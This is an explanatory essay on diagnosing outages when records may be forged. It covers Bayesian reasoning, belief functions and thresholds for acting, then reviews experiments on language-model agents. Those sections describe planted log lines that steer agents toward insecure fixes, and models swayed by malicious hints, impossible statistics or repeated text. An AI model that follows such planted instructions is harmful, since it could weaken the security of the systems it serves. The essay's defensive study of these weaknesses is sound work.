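If nobody could have forged two records together, an engineer can give each its own tampering probability and multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose she reads the certificate from the database server and finds that it has expired. If there is a 1 percent chance that an intruder is presenting an old certificate, and the reading is otherwise always right, its likelihood ratio is 100. Adding this reading to one log line raises the probability from 79 percent to 99.7 percent. If the same intruder might control both machines, she also needs a hypothesis that the intruder tampered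 with both records.

### When unanimous evidence lowers confidence

In the table, ten matching lines are weaker evidence of an expired certificate than one line is. An expired certificate would produce the line on all ten attempts only 35 percent of the time, while the forger would produce it every time, so the more consistently the line appears, the more likely forgery becomes.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, study this effect when the hidden problem need not be deliberate. They imagine a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But 1 percent of all pots are contaminated, and these test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they come from. Five positive results in five tests make a British origin about 95 percent probable.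 Further positive results reduce that probability, because contamination becomes a better explanation. It falls to about 62 percent after 20 positive results in 20 tests, and approaches 50 percent as more follow.

The researchers then apply the same reasoning to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with people who had watched a simulated crime. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. The researchers suppose that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, and that in a biased line-up each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 percent with ten. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses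 are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule about the Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases. If the judges unanimously found a defendant guilty, the defendant went free. In their model, the rule makes convictions more reliable, though they acknowledge that real judges talk to one another and that the exact curves are probably wrong.

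Agreement is suspicious in these examples only because honest sources would often disagree. Witnesses identify the suspect 90 percent of the time in a biased line-up, but only 52 percent of the time in a fair line-up with a guilty suspect. If witnesses at a fair line-up always recognized a guilty person, adding more unanimous witnesses would never reduce the probability of guilt. The engineer should therefore ask how much disagreement she would expect from honest records. Ten working clocks should agree to within seconds, so their agreement is no cause for concern. Ten customers who describe a failure in the same words are suspicious, because honest customers would usually word it differently. A forger who understands this will add a few discrepancies, so discrepancies are only weak evidence that records are genuine.

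### When nobody can estimate the tampering probability

Sometimes the engineer doesn't have to estimate *a* precisely. The log line makes an expired certificate more likely than not as long as *a* is below about 0.22. If she only needs to know whether an expired certificate is more likely than not, she only has to decide whether *a* is below that threshold. Otherwise she has three main alternatives, each with a serious drawback.

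If she thinks *a* lies between 0.01 and 0.3, she can avoid false precision by reporting a range of 43 to 92 percent for the probability of an expired certificate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks why anyone's degree of belief in a climate forecast should be 0.75 and not 0.75001.

The main objection to using ranges of probability is that evidence can widen them, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a status light is red if the certificate has expired and green if it is sound, but an adversary may have swapped the wires. The engineer starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 that the certificate has expired, and knows nothing about *a*, the probability that the wires were swapped. The probability of an expired certificate becomes 1 − *a* if the light is red and *a* if it is green, and either could be anything from 0 to 1. So she knows before she looks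 that either color will leave her with no definite opinion. Eva and Stern reply in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to lose opinions as they gather evidence, so dilation is not merely a quirk of using ranges.

A range that includes every possibility may also never narrow. Someone who starts out certain that the wires are swapped will remain certain whatever the light does, so no experience with the light can remove that starting point from the range. Vallinder examines this difficulty in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, but Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that it does not affect a large class of ranges. In practice the engineer should rule out the extremes, but to do so she needs to know something about the adversary.

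**Worst-case reasoning.** She can assume that the suspect wrote everything the suspect could have written, and check whether the remaining records still support her diagnosis. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, in which a program may have to check that a number supplied by an adversary is prime. Because the adversary picks the number, the program can't rely on the usual proportion of primes. It instead assumes the number is not prime and limits the chance that it will pass. Each round of a standard test catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so the chance that one passes 64 rounds is at most one in 2¹²⁸. This guarantee assumes working hardware, and the researchers estimate that the chance of a stray memory error making the program accept non-primes is about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is vastly greater than one in 2¹²⁸.

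Worst-case reasoning throws away good evidence. It ignores a log line with a 1 percent chance of being forged as completely as one with a 90 percent chance. If every record has a possible forger and an investigator suspects them all, she has no evidence left. The Belgian authorities who dismissed the genuine German plans in 1940 made a similar mistake.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an investigator assign part of her belief to "don't know" without dividing it among the possible causes. To discount a source, she multiplies its support for each conclusion by 1 − *a* and moves the rest to "don't know". *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) attributes this rule to Glenn Shafer. If the log line would otherwise prove that the certificate has expired and *a* is 0.3, she puts 0.7 on "expired", 0.3 on "don't know" and nothing on "sound".

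Dempster's rule, the theory's method for combining sources, gives no answer when sources completely contradict each other. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) explains that discounting can get around this. Suppose the log line indicates an expired certificate and the database server presents a valid one. The engineer discounts the log by 0.3 and the server by 0.01. The rule multiplies the beliefs from the two sources, drops the contradictory combination and rescales the rest. The result is about 0.97 on "sound", 0.02 on "expired" and 0.01 on "don't know".

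But she still needs a value for *a*. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) notes that discounting requires knowing each source's reliability, and describes methods that estimate it from how much a source conflicts with the others. These methods are dangerous against an adversary, because someone who controls three of four sources can make the honest one look the least reliable.

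Discounting also treats a forged record as uninformative, although a forger's choice of lie may be informative, as in the case where the log line lowered the probability to 18 percent. A version called contextual discounting lets reliability depend on which hypothesis is true, but requires even more numbers. Smith (2022) nevertheless defends belief functions, the theory's measures of belief, and argues that they make belief respect the evidence better than ranges of probabilities do.

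### Whether doubt lets an adversary block every diagnosis

If a small chance of forgery weakens a record so much, an adversary might not need to forge anything. A rumor of tampering could stop the team from reaching any conclusion, which is the aim of ambiguity-increasing deception.

The objection holds for records that the adversary could have written, but doubting those records is no reason to doubt the others. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a customer forged the log line, which puts the probability of an expired certificate at 43 percent. If she then reads the certificate from the database server and finds that it has expired, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability rises to about 98.7 percent.

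A vague rumor also gives her no way to set *a*, so she should ask for a suspicion specific enough to check. If she finds the false text in a customer's order, she has learned that somebody is planting log lines, which is an important part of the diagnosis. An adversary who forges records to create doubt therefore risks exposing the attack.

An investigator can't identify the cause from the records she can reach if the adversary could have written all of them. She would then be wrong to report a confident diagnosis, however she calculated it.

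### Scoring calibration

An engineer can check her probabilities by recording them and comparing them with what turns out to be true. She is well calibrated if the causes she gives an 80 percent probability are correct about 80 percent of the time. If she reports ranges, she can count how often they contain the true value, as Bara did with the revenue estimates.

Calibration isn't enough. If a fifth of outages come from expired certificates, someone who answers "20 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which outages those are. The Brier score also rewards people for telling cases apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the diagnosis was right, 0 if it was wrong), averaged over all diagnoses, and lower is better. A diagnosis given at 96 percent scores 0.0016 if it is right and about 0.92 if it is wrong. On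 average, people get their best score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Suppose *a* really is 0.05, so that 79 percent of the outages with a certificate line come from expired certificates. An engineer who says 96 percent for each has a Brier score of about 0.195, while one who says 79 percent has a score of about 0.166. But if the test includes only outages without forgeries, their scores are about 0.041 and 0.069, so the more careful engineer gets the worse score. A fair test has to include planted records, and it should report scores for honest and forged cases separately so that good results on many honest cases don't hide bad results on a few forged ones.

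The scorer also needs to establish the true causes from evidence the forger could not have written. If the team closes an incident because of a forged log line and later uses its own report as the answer key, it will count a wrong diagnosis as correct.

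## Choosing the next test and deciding when to act

If there is a 30 percent chance that a customer forged the log line, the engineer puts the probability of an expired certificate at 43 percent. She can replace the certificate, leave it alone, or look for more evidence first. To compare these options, she needs the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do by seeing a test result before deciding. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that this calculation can be used both to pick the next observation and to decide when to stop looking and act.

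### Tests that could change the decision

A test helps only if the possible causes would produce different results. Opening the same log again is useless, because the line will still be there whatever caused the failure. Retrying the connection and checking whether the line is logged again is not much better. A forger would write the line every time, so the probability of an expired certificate falls from 43 to 42 percent if it appears again and rises to 69 percent if it doesn't.

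Reading the certificate directly from the database server is a much better test, because the customer she suspects can't influence the result. If this check is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not the certificate has expired, an "expired" result has a likelihood ratio of 99 and raises the probability to about 99 percent. A "valid" result lowers it to less than 1 percent.

Tests also differ in how long they take. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) show that if a device has exactly one faulty part, the fastest plan on average is to divide each part's probability of being at fault by the time needed to check it, then check the parts from the highest result to the lowest. Suppose the engineer gives the certificate 43 percent, an outsider 30 percent and the switch 27 percent, and the checks take 1, 5 and 20 minutes respectively. Checking in that order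 takes about 9 minutes on average, while the reverse order takes about 24. But the rule assumes that inspecting a part reveals its true condition. Rereading the log may not do that, so it would be a poor choice even though it takes only seconds.

### When the checking tool is on a suspect machine

Suppose the engineer instead suspects an intruder on the checkout server, again with a probability of 30 percent. She logs in to that server and runs the program that displays the database's certificate. An intruder could have replaced the program with one that always shows an old date, so the same person may have written both the log line and the test result. Their combined likelihood ratio is

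[0.7 × 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.3] / [0.7 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.3] ≈ 3.1

The log line alone had a ratio of about 3.0. The check raises the probability from 43.1 to 43.5 percent, whereas the same check run from a clean machine would have raised it to about 99. She should run it from her laptop, over a connection that doesn't pass through the checkout server. If she suspects the database server too, she can ask the company that issued the certificate whether it has issued a newer one.

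Research on testing under attack also depends on a trusted base. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) assumes that an attacker can falsify any sensor but can't change the controller's commands or its checking software. Secret test signals can expose a replayed recording, but the paper's controller tests a particular suspected sensor. It estimates the system's state with and without that sensor, then considers only commands that would be safe under both estimates and chooses the one for which the predicted readings differ most.

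The researchers simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor, and ran each attack 50 times. In the longer attacks, the pole fell every time with the older methods. The new method failed much less often, and did best when it used both alarms and test commands. After an attack on the wheel sensor ended, for instance, the version with test commands cleared that sensor sooner. Test commands disturb the cart, so the controller used them only when it was unsure, which in the best-performing version meant a probability of attack between 0.50 and 0.59.

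An adversary who can predict the next test can prepare for it. Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore randomize the defender's choices in *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (2022), where the attacker can see everything. An engineer with twenty similar servers can similarly choose at random which ones to inspect.

### The threshold for acting

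If the engineer replaces the certificate, she risks the cost of a wrong action, with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the certificate has expired. If she leaves it alone, she risks the cost of wrongly waiting, with probability *p*. Acting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > cost of wrong action / (cost of wrong action + cost of wrongly waiting)

Pauker and Kassirer derived this threshold for doctors who must decide on a treatment without further tests, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*.

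Suppose that replacing the certificate means restarting a database that the whole company uses. Replacing it unnecessarily costs the equivalent of nine hours of lost orders, while leaving an expired certificate in place costs one hour of lost orders. The threshold for replacing it is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent.

When the engineer trusted the log line, she got a probability of 96 percent and would have restarted the database. The corrected figure of 43 percent is well below the threshold. Even with only a 5 percent chance of forgery, the probability is 79 percent, and she should still wait. The log line alone justifies the restart only if the chance of forgery is below about 1.5 percent. More log lines wouldn't help much, because with a 5 percent chance of forgery they can never raise the probability above about 83 percent. The certificate reading from a clean machine raises it above the threshold.

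The harms of acting and of waiting can be harder to judge than the probability. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that thresholds calculated from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment were typically 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of tuberculosis was below 20 to 50 percent. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. An engineer may likewise fear breaking the database more than prolonging an outage, so it makes sense for a team to agree on how bad each outcome would be before anything fails.

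### How much delay a check is worth

At 43 percent, the engineer's best choice without another test is to wait, with an expected loss of 0.43 hours of orders. If she reads the certificate first and follows the result, the expected loss from a mistake falls to about 0.06 hours. Reading the certificate is worth a delay of up to about 22 minutes and takes only one minute. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) gives the general rule, which is to run a test only if its value exceeds its cost.

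Considering one test at a time can make an investigator stop too early. Suppose there are two independent tests, and a positive result on either has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of a certificate fault. One positive result would raise the probability of that fault from 43 to 79 percent, which isn't enough to act on, but two would raise it to 95 percent. Heckerman and colleagues note that analysts usually look only one test ahead anyway, because working through every possible sequence takes too much computing.

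False sources slow an investigation. In *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, Li, Mo and Hao (2019) study *s* sensors that keep taking readings until a detector can choose between two hypotheses. If an adversary controls *c* of the sensors, the worst attack is to make them behave as they would if the other hypothesis were true. Each false sensor cancels an honest one, so evidence accumulates only as fast as it would from *s* − 2*c* honest sensors. With ten sensors, a very reliable decision takes about 1.7 times as long if two are false and five times as long if four are false, and if five are false the detector can never decide.

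A real outage may not allow that much time. The doctors in one study that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed had a threshold of about 80 percent for stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, but only about 3 percent for unstable ones. If the shop would lose 12 hours' worth of orders by wrongly waiting, instead of one hour's worth, the engineer's threshold would fall to about 43 percent, and she could reasonably restart the database based on the log line alone.

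An outsider who is provoking the errors can exploit this by sending more bad requests. That makes the outage worse and lowers the threshold for applying whatever remedy the log supports. The team can respond by reducing the harm from the delay, for example by taking orders over the phone while the engineer runs her check.

### Reversible first steps

The engineer can also look for an action that would do less harm if she is wrong. Suppose the shop has a standby copy of the database with its own, newer certificate, connected to the same switch. Sending orders there unnecessarily would be as bad as losing half an hour's worth of orders, mostly because of the work of copying them back. The threshold for this step is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent, so she can take it at 43 percent.

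She can start with one order in twenty and move the rest only if those go through. This also works as a test, because a failing switch would disrupt both databases. Breese and Heckerman analyze the same kind of step for a computer that can't print over a network. The user prints to a local printer, checks whether that works, and then restores the original setting.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking the conditions for an automated repair beforehand, trying the repair on a small part of the system, and undoing it if the service doesn't recover. The paper reviews 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could also run their own read-only queries, and two could change the system they were diagnosing. Neither of the two had controlled evidence of better outcomes in live use.

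One of the two, STRATUS, undoes repairs that make things worse. Its guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the system at the same time, but an intruder might well be. Some consequences also remain after a repair is undone. If the engineer switches off certificate checks for ten minutes, an impostor server could collect customers' details in that time, and switching the checks back on won't recover them.

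A repair that seems to work can be misleading too. An outsider who is causing the errors can stop as soon as the team makes the change the outsider wanted, and engineers usually take the end of the errors as strong evidence that they found the cause. With several checkout servers, the engineer can apply the change to a random half and compare the two halves. An outsider who can't tell which servers have changed can't make the errors stop on only those.

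### Remedies that would help an adversary

The remedies that Pasquini and colleagues planted would have made the system less secure. Applying one could let an intruder in, which is much worse than wasted effort. If wrongly installing the software named in a log would do 999 times as much harm as wrongly waiting, the threshold for installing it is a 99.9 percent probability that it is the right fix.

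The estimate of *a* should also rise if the remedy would benefit someone who could have written the record. A log line containing a recommendation to switch off certificate checks is more suspicious than one that only records an expired certificate. Such a remedy therefore needs stronger evidence, and the record containing the recommendation is weaker evidence for it.

The engineer can often fix the same fault in a way that doesn't help an adversary. If the certificate has expired, she can get a new one from the usual issuer and leave the checks on. If a program needs an update, she can take the name, version and download address from the maker's own documentation. She can still use the log to decide where to look, but nobody who writes to it can then choose what she installs.

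### Separating the evidence from the judgment

An agent that searches raw records, decides what matters and names the cause gives planted text several chances to influence it. Some designs have an ordinary program gather the evidence and leave only the judgment to a language model. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, describe one such system:

1. A program compares each measurement with its normal behavior over the whole day. It also looks for slow or failed calls between services and for telltale bursts of log entries.
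2. It writes an evidence card for each anomaly, with the component, the type of resource, the starting time, the supporting measurements and some possible reasons.
3. If several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine.
4. A language model reads the cards, requests more detail through a fixed set of read-only tools, and names the cause. It can't run code.

The researchers tested EviRCA on OpenRCA, a public collection of 335 failures in three company systems, and counted an answer as correct only if every requested detail was right. EviRCA was correct in 43.9 percent of cases with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6 percent with Qwen3.7-Plus. Older methods reached at most 15.2 percent with the same models. With DeepSeek, EviRCA also processed 15 to 26 times less text than an agent that wrote its own code to search the records.

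Judgment was still the main difficulty. The faulty component was missing from the evidence in 22.5 percent of the single-fault failures. In 35 percent, the model blamed a component further along the chain that had a stronger anomaly. An adversary might exploit this by causing a large disturbance somewhere harmless. A second model would be a weak safeguard, since both models failed on more than 80 percent of the cases that either one failed on.

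Wang and colleagues did not test EviRCA on forged telemetry. Its design should make some attacks harder, because an outsider can't put a false explanation into a processor-load figure. But the program would still produce a normal-looking card from falsified measurements. The researchers say the model never reads raw telemetry, yet one of the tools returns raw log lines, so a planted explanation like those of Pasquini and colleagues could still reach the model. Hiding the fields that outsiders can write would close that route. The program could also list on its card who could have written each record.

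EviRCA is also built to always give an answer. If no anomaly is strong enough for a card, the program forwards the nearest candidates. The system then adjusts the number of causes to match the number of faults, which OpenRCA supplies. In a real investigation, nobody supplies that number, and the surviving records may not identify any cause.

### When to report insufficient evidence

The engineer should stop testing when one cause passes the threshold for its remedy, or when no remaining test or combination of tests is worth the delay. If no cause has passed its threshold by then, she should report that the evidence is insufficient. HunterAgent does this when it has no explanations left within its budget. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers should score such a report as correct when the evidence can't separate the remaining causes, because scoring it as a failure rewards guessing.

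The report should name the remaining causes and the evidence that would distinguish them. Suppose the engineer thinks an intruder may control both the checkout server and the database server, and the certificate's issuer is closed until morning. She can report that she can't confirm an expired certificate, that the issuer's records would show whether a newer one exists, and that nobody should restart the database before then. She can still send orders to the standby if the evidence meets the lower threshold for that step.

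### What a finding should contain

The people who act on the engineer's finding may not have seen the evidence. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) asked six staff at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, to judge AI agents' reports on two real test failures. The staff found the evidence section among the most useful parts, because it helped them find relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the confidence value hard to interpret because nobody had calibrated it. They also warned that a plausible but wrong cause could keep influencing an investigator who had put the report aside.

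The staff wanted reports to hide the less relevant sections at first, including assumptions and limitations. That makes a report easier to read, but if someone may have forged the evidence, the most important assumption is about who could have written it. The report should state that assumption beside the cause, as in this finding for the checkout failure.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
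| Cause | The database server's certificate has expired, so the checkout service refuses to connect. |
| Confidence | About 99 percent, assuming a 30 percent chance that a customer forged the log line and a 1 percent error rate for the certificate check. |
| Records it depends on | The certificate, read from the database server with the engineer's laptop. Without the log line, confidence would be 96 percent. Without the certificate reading, it would be 43 percent. |
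| Who could have written them | The issuer set the expiry date, and the database server chose which certificate to show. The checkout program or any customer could have written the log line. |
| What would overturn it | The issuer has a record of a newer certificate for this server, or connections still fail with a new certificate. |

The third row shows that the diagnosis would hold without the log line. If somebody later finds the planted text in a delivery note, the team will need to investigate the customer, but the certificate will still need replacing. It also shows that the diagnosis depends heavily on the database server, so anyone who doubts the server will know which record to check again.

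Findings also become evidence in later investigations. Agents such as ARGUS look up similar past incidents, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent may retrieve an incorrect diagnosis as support for the next one. They recommend storing each diagnosis with its verified outcome and an expiry date. Otherwise, a customer who fools the team once could influence its diagnoses for years without forging anything else.

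## How well language-model agents do this, and how to test them

An agent that diagnoses a failure has to identify which sources deserve more trust and use that judgment in its answer. In several experiments, models identified the more trustworthy sources, but this didn't affect their answers.

### Knowing a source's record and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is or which version is current. In the main test of reliability, one source's earlier reports had matched a trusted check 7 times out of 8, and the other's had matched 4 times. The researchers asked each model, in separate sessions, which source had the better record and which of the two answers it supported. Then they swapped the records, left everything else the same, and asked again.

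If a model uses the records, swapping them should change its answer. The researchers measured how many percentage points the swap added to or subtracted from the rate at which the model chose a given answer. They did the same for other features, including whether the reports had separate evidence roots and which report came first in the text. Each model answered 24,000 questions. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. For text order, it shows only the size of the effect.

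| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

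All seven models almost always identified the better record, but swapping the records changed their answers by between 0 and 100 points. GPT-6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the test, followed the better record every time and hardly responded to independence. GPT-5.4 did nearly the reverse. Some of the smaller models couldn't identify the better record.

GPT-6 Sol does sometimes take shared origins into account, despite the 0.7. In a simpler comparison, its choice changed by 42.3 points depending on whether two speakers passed on the same original observation or each had their own. A model's response to independence in one arrangement of evidence is therefore a poor guide to its response in another.

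Zhang and colleagues did not specify a correct answer for these questions, but Bayes' rule gives one if nothing else distinguishes the reports. Suppose one source is right 7/8 of the time and the other is right 1/2 of the time. When they contradict each other on a question with two possible answers, the odds in favor of the better source are (7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model should choose the better source's answer every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

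The differences mostly disappeared when the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question. All seven models in the table then answered correctly at least about 97 percent of the time. An engineer can therefore help an agent a great deal by giving it an independent channel, such as permission to read the certificate from the database server.

### Instructions that change how a model weighs evidence

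The researchers also tried to get three Qwen models to use source records more. They restated the relevant facts in plain sentences, then arranged the same facts in a ledger, and finally added a general rule for weighing evidence.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-27B: effect of swapping records | Qwen3.6-27B: effect of swapping records |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 |
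| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighing rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Arranging the facts made little difference, but the rule had a large effect. On the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, swapping records had an effect of less than 1 point in every condition, though the rule made that model more responsive to independence.

In one condition, adding only irrelevant text of similar length reduced the effect of text order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. So if an agent improves after engineers add a warning to its instructions, they should check whether other text of the same length would have helped as much.

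The results suggest that a diagnosing agent should be shown who could have written each record, beside the record itself, and told how to take that into account. Support for this is limited so far, because the experiment covered three models from one family and every description of a source was true.

### Trust that spreads from one kind of claim to another

A model can also learn to trust a source based on the source's track record. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two villagers, one right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All six chose to consult the better forecaster at least 96 percent of the time. They also rated a new river forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points higher on a 100-point scale when it came from the better forecaster.

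The villagers then explained other local events, such as a fever that returned every summer. Five of the models gave more credence to a natural explanation, such as nearby goat pens, when the better river forecaster endorsed it. His record added almost no credence to explanations that involved spirits. The models therefore limited their trust by topic, but the log contained no evidence that a good river forecaster knows what causes fevers either.

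An adversary could exploit an agent that trusts a source on one kind of claim because it was reliable on another. A compromised service could report thousands of routine events correctly and then blame one failure on the wrong component. Engineers who keep track records of sources for an agent should keep a separate record for each kind of claim.

Someone also has to check the reports, or the agent has no record to learn from. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a model labelled "luna low" estimated how reliable other players' reports were. Warning the model that reports were sometimes inaccurate lowered its estimate only from 0.83 to 0.77. When the game scored its estimates and revealed the truth after each round, its estimate started at 0.51 and rose to 0.76 as the record accumulated.

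### Hints from sources known to be unreliable

Telling a model outright that a source is unreliable may not be enough, at least if the model is small. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, along with a hint that someone favored one of the options. In one experiment, they told two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how often the source was right.

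If the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

A hint from a source that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, so it should multiply the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The factor should be about 0.16 for a source that is right 5 percent of the time and 57 for one that is right 95 percent of the time, or about 360 times as large. The measured factor was only about 4.3 times as large at 95 percent as at 5 percent for Qwen, and 1.5 times as large for Gemma.

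Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by roughly half. When the researchers put ordinary hints inside a quoted passage, a warning to distrust the passage reduced the hints' effect but did not eliminate it. Pandey and Bhujang found a similar effect when they marked log fields as untrusted. Both models are very small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

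### Impossible statistics

Checking a record for internal contradictions can reveal that it is forged. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models make such checks when combining several sources. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the rest and supported its estimate with a description of its method and some statistics. In some versions the statistics were impossible. For example, the source reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent from a sample of 2,400 customers. A sample of that size would give an interval about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

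When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models named the flaw in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The models did worse with an implausibly strong correlation in a public-health claim, which GPT-5.4 caught 20 percent of the time and the others 75 to 97 percent. No model caught an impossible significance value in a marketing claim more than 23 percent of the time. The researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw, because the models also criticized every valid claim.

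In the message thread, describing a sound method moved the models' estimates a long way toward the dissenting source. Adding valid statistics moved them further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74 percent of that further movement. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval most often, but in only 29 percent of runs. It still endorsed the source in about half of the runs where it questioned the interval.

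Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. The researchers then gave the models a checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, which no real investigator would have in advance. The table shows how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average (0) toward the dissenting source's figure (1).

| Model | Impossible statistics: before, after checklist | Valid statistics: before, after checklist |
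|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.19 | 0.72, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.26 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.24, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.71, 0.81 |

The checklist seems to have helped models somewhat in telling valid statistics from impossible ones, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that it only made them more distrustful in general. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost little trust in the valid ones. But Opus and Sonnet lost much of their trust in valid statistics, which is a serious drawback, and Qwen and OLMo trusted impossible ones slightly more.

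An engineer can use an ordinary program instead of a model for checks like these. The program can compare an interval with its sample size, or a flow reading with the flows around it, and reject anything impossible before it reaches the model. HunterAgent's fixed program does this for proposed events.

### When repetition overrides the source

A model may prefer more reliable sources and still change its answer when a less reliable source repeats its claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organizations. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. They generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

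The researchers then set a government source against social media in three ways:

- They showed the same table twice, from two different social media users. The models' preferences shifted by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 now favored social media.
- They showed the table once and named both users above it. The average shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government.
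- They showed the table twice, both times from the same user. The average shift was 30 points, and all 13 again favored social media.

So the models responded mainly to the repetition of the text, and the number of people behind it had little effect. Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore their original preferences. Further training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79 percent.

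Schuster and colleagues used models that are now old, and had them choose an answer without reasoning first. The experiments with clinical trials showed that newer models can still count shared evidence more than once. An outsider can often repeat a log line by sending the same request again, so engineers should merge exact copies before an agent reads them and keep the count in a separate field.

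### Settling on the first plausible cause

In the experiments so far, the researchers gave each model its evidence. An agent investigating a failure also has to find the evidence, and may stop looking too soon.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* tested six open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, on 300 recorded faults in two computer systems, for a total of 48,000 diagnoses. The best model, Qwen 3 32B, included the right component and type of fault among its first three suggestions in at most 36 percent of cases on the easier system and 9 percent on the harder one. Random guessing would have succeeded in about 6 and 0.4 percent of cases, respectively.

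The researchers listed 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in about 3,000 of the runs. Four were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one explanation early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after contrary evidence appeared. Runs with any one of these were at least 45 percent less likely to be correct. The failures may not have caused the errors, since a difficult fault could lead to both. Leaving out the request traces often improved the results, apparently because models that had them concentrated on calls between services and missed other connections. An outsider who can generate a lot of traffic might be able to cause the same distraction on purpose.

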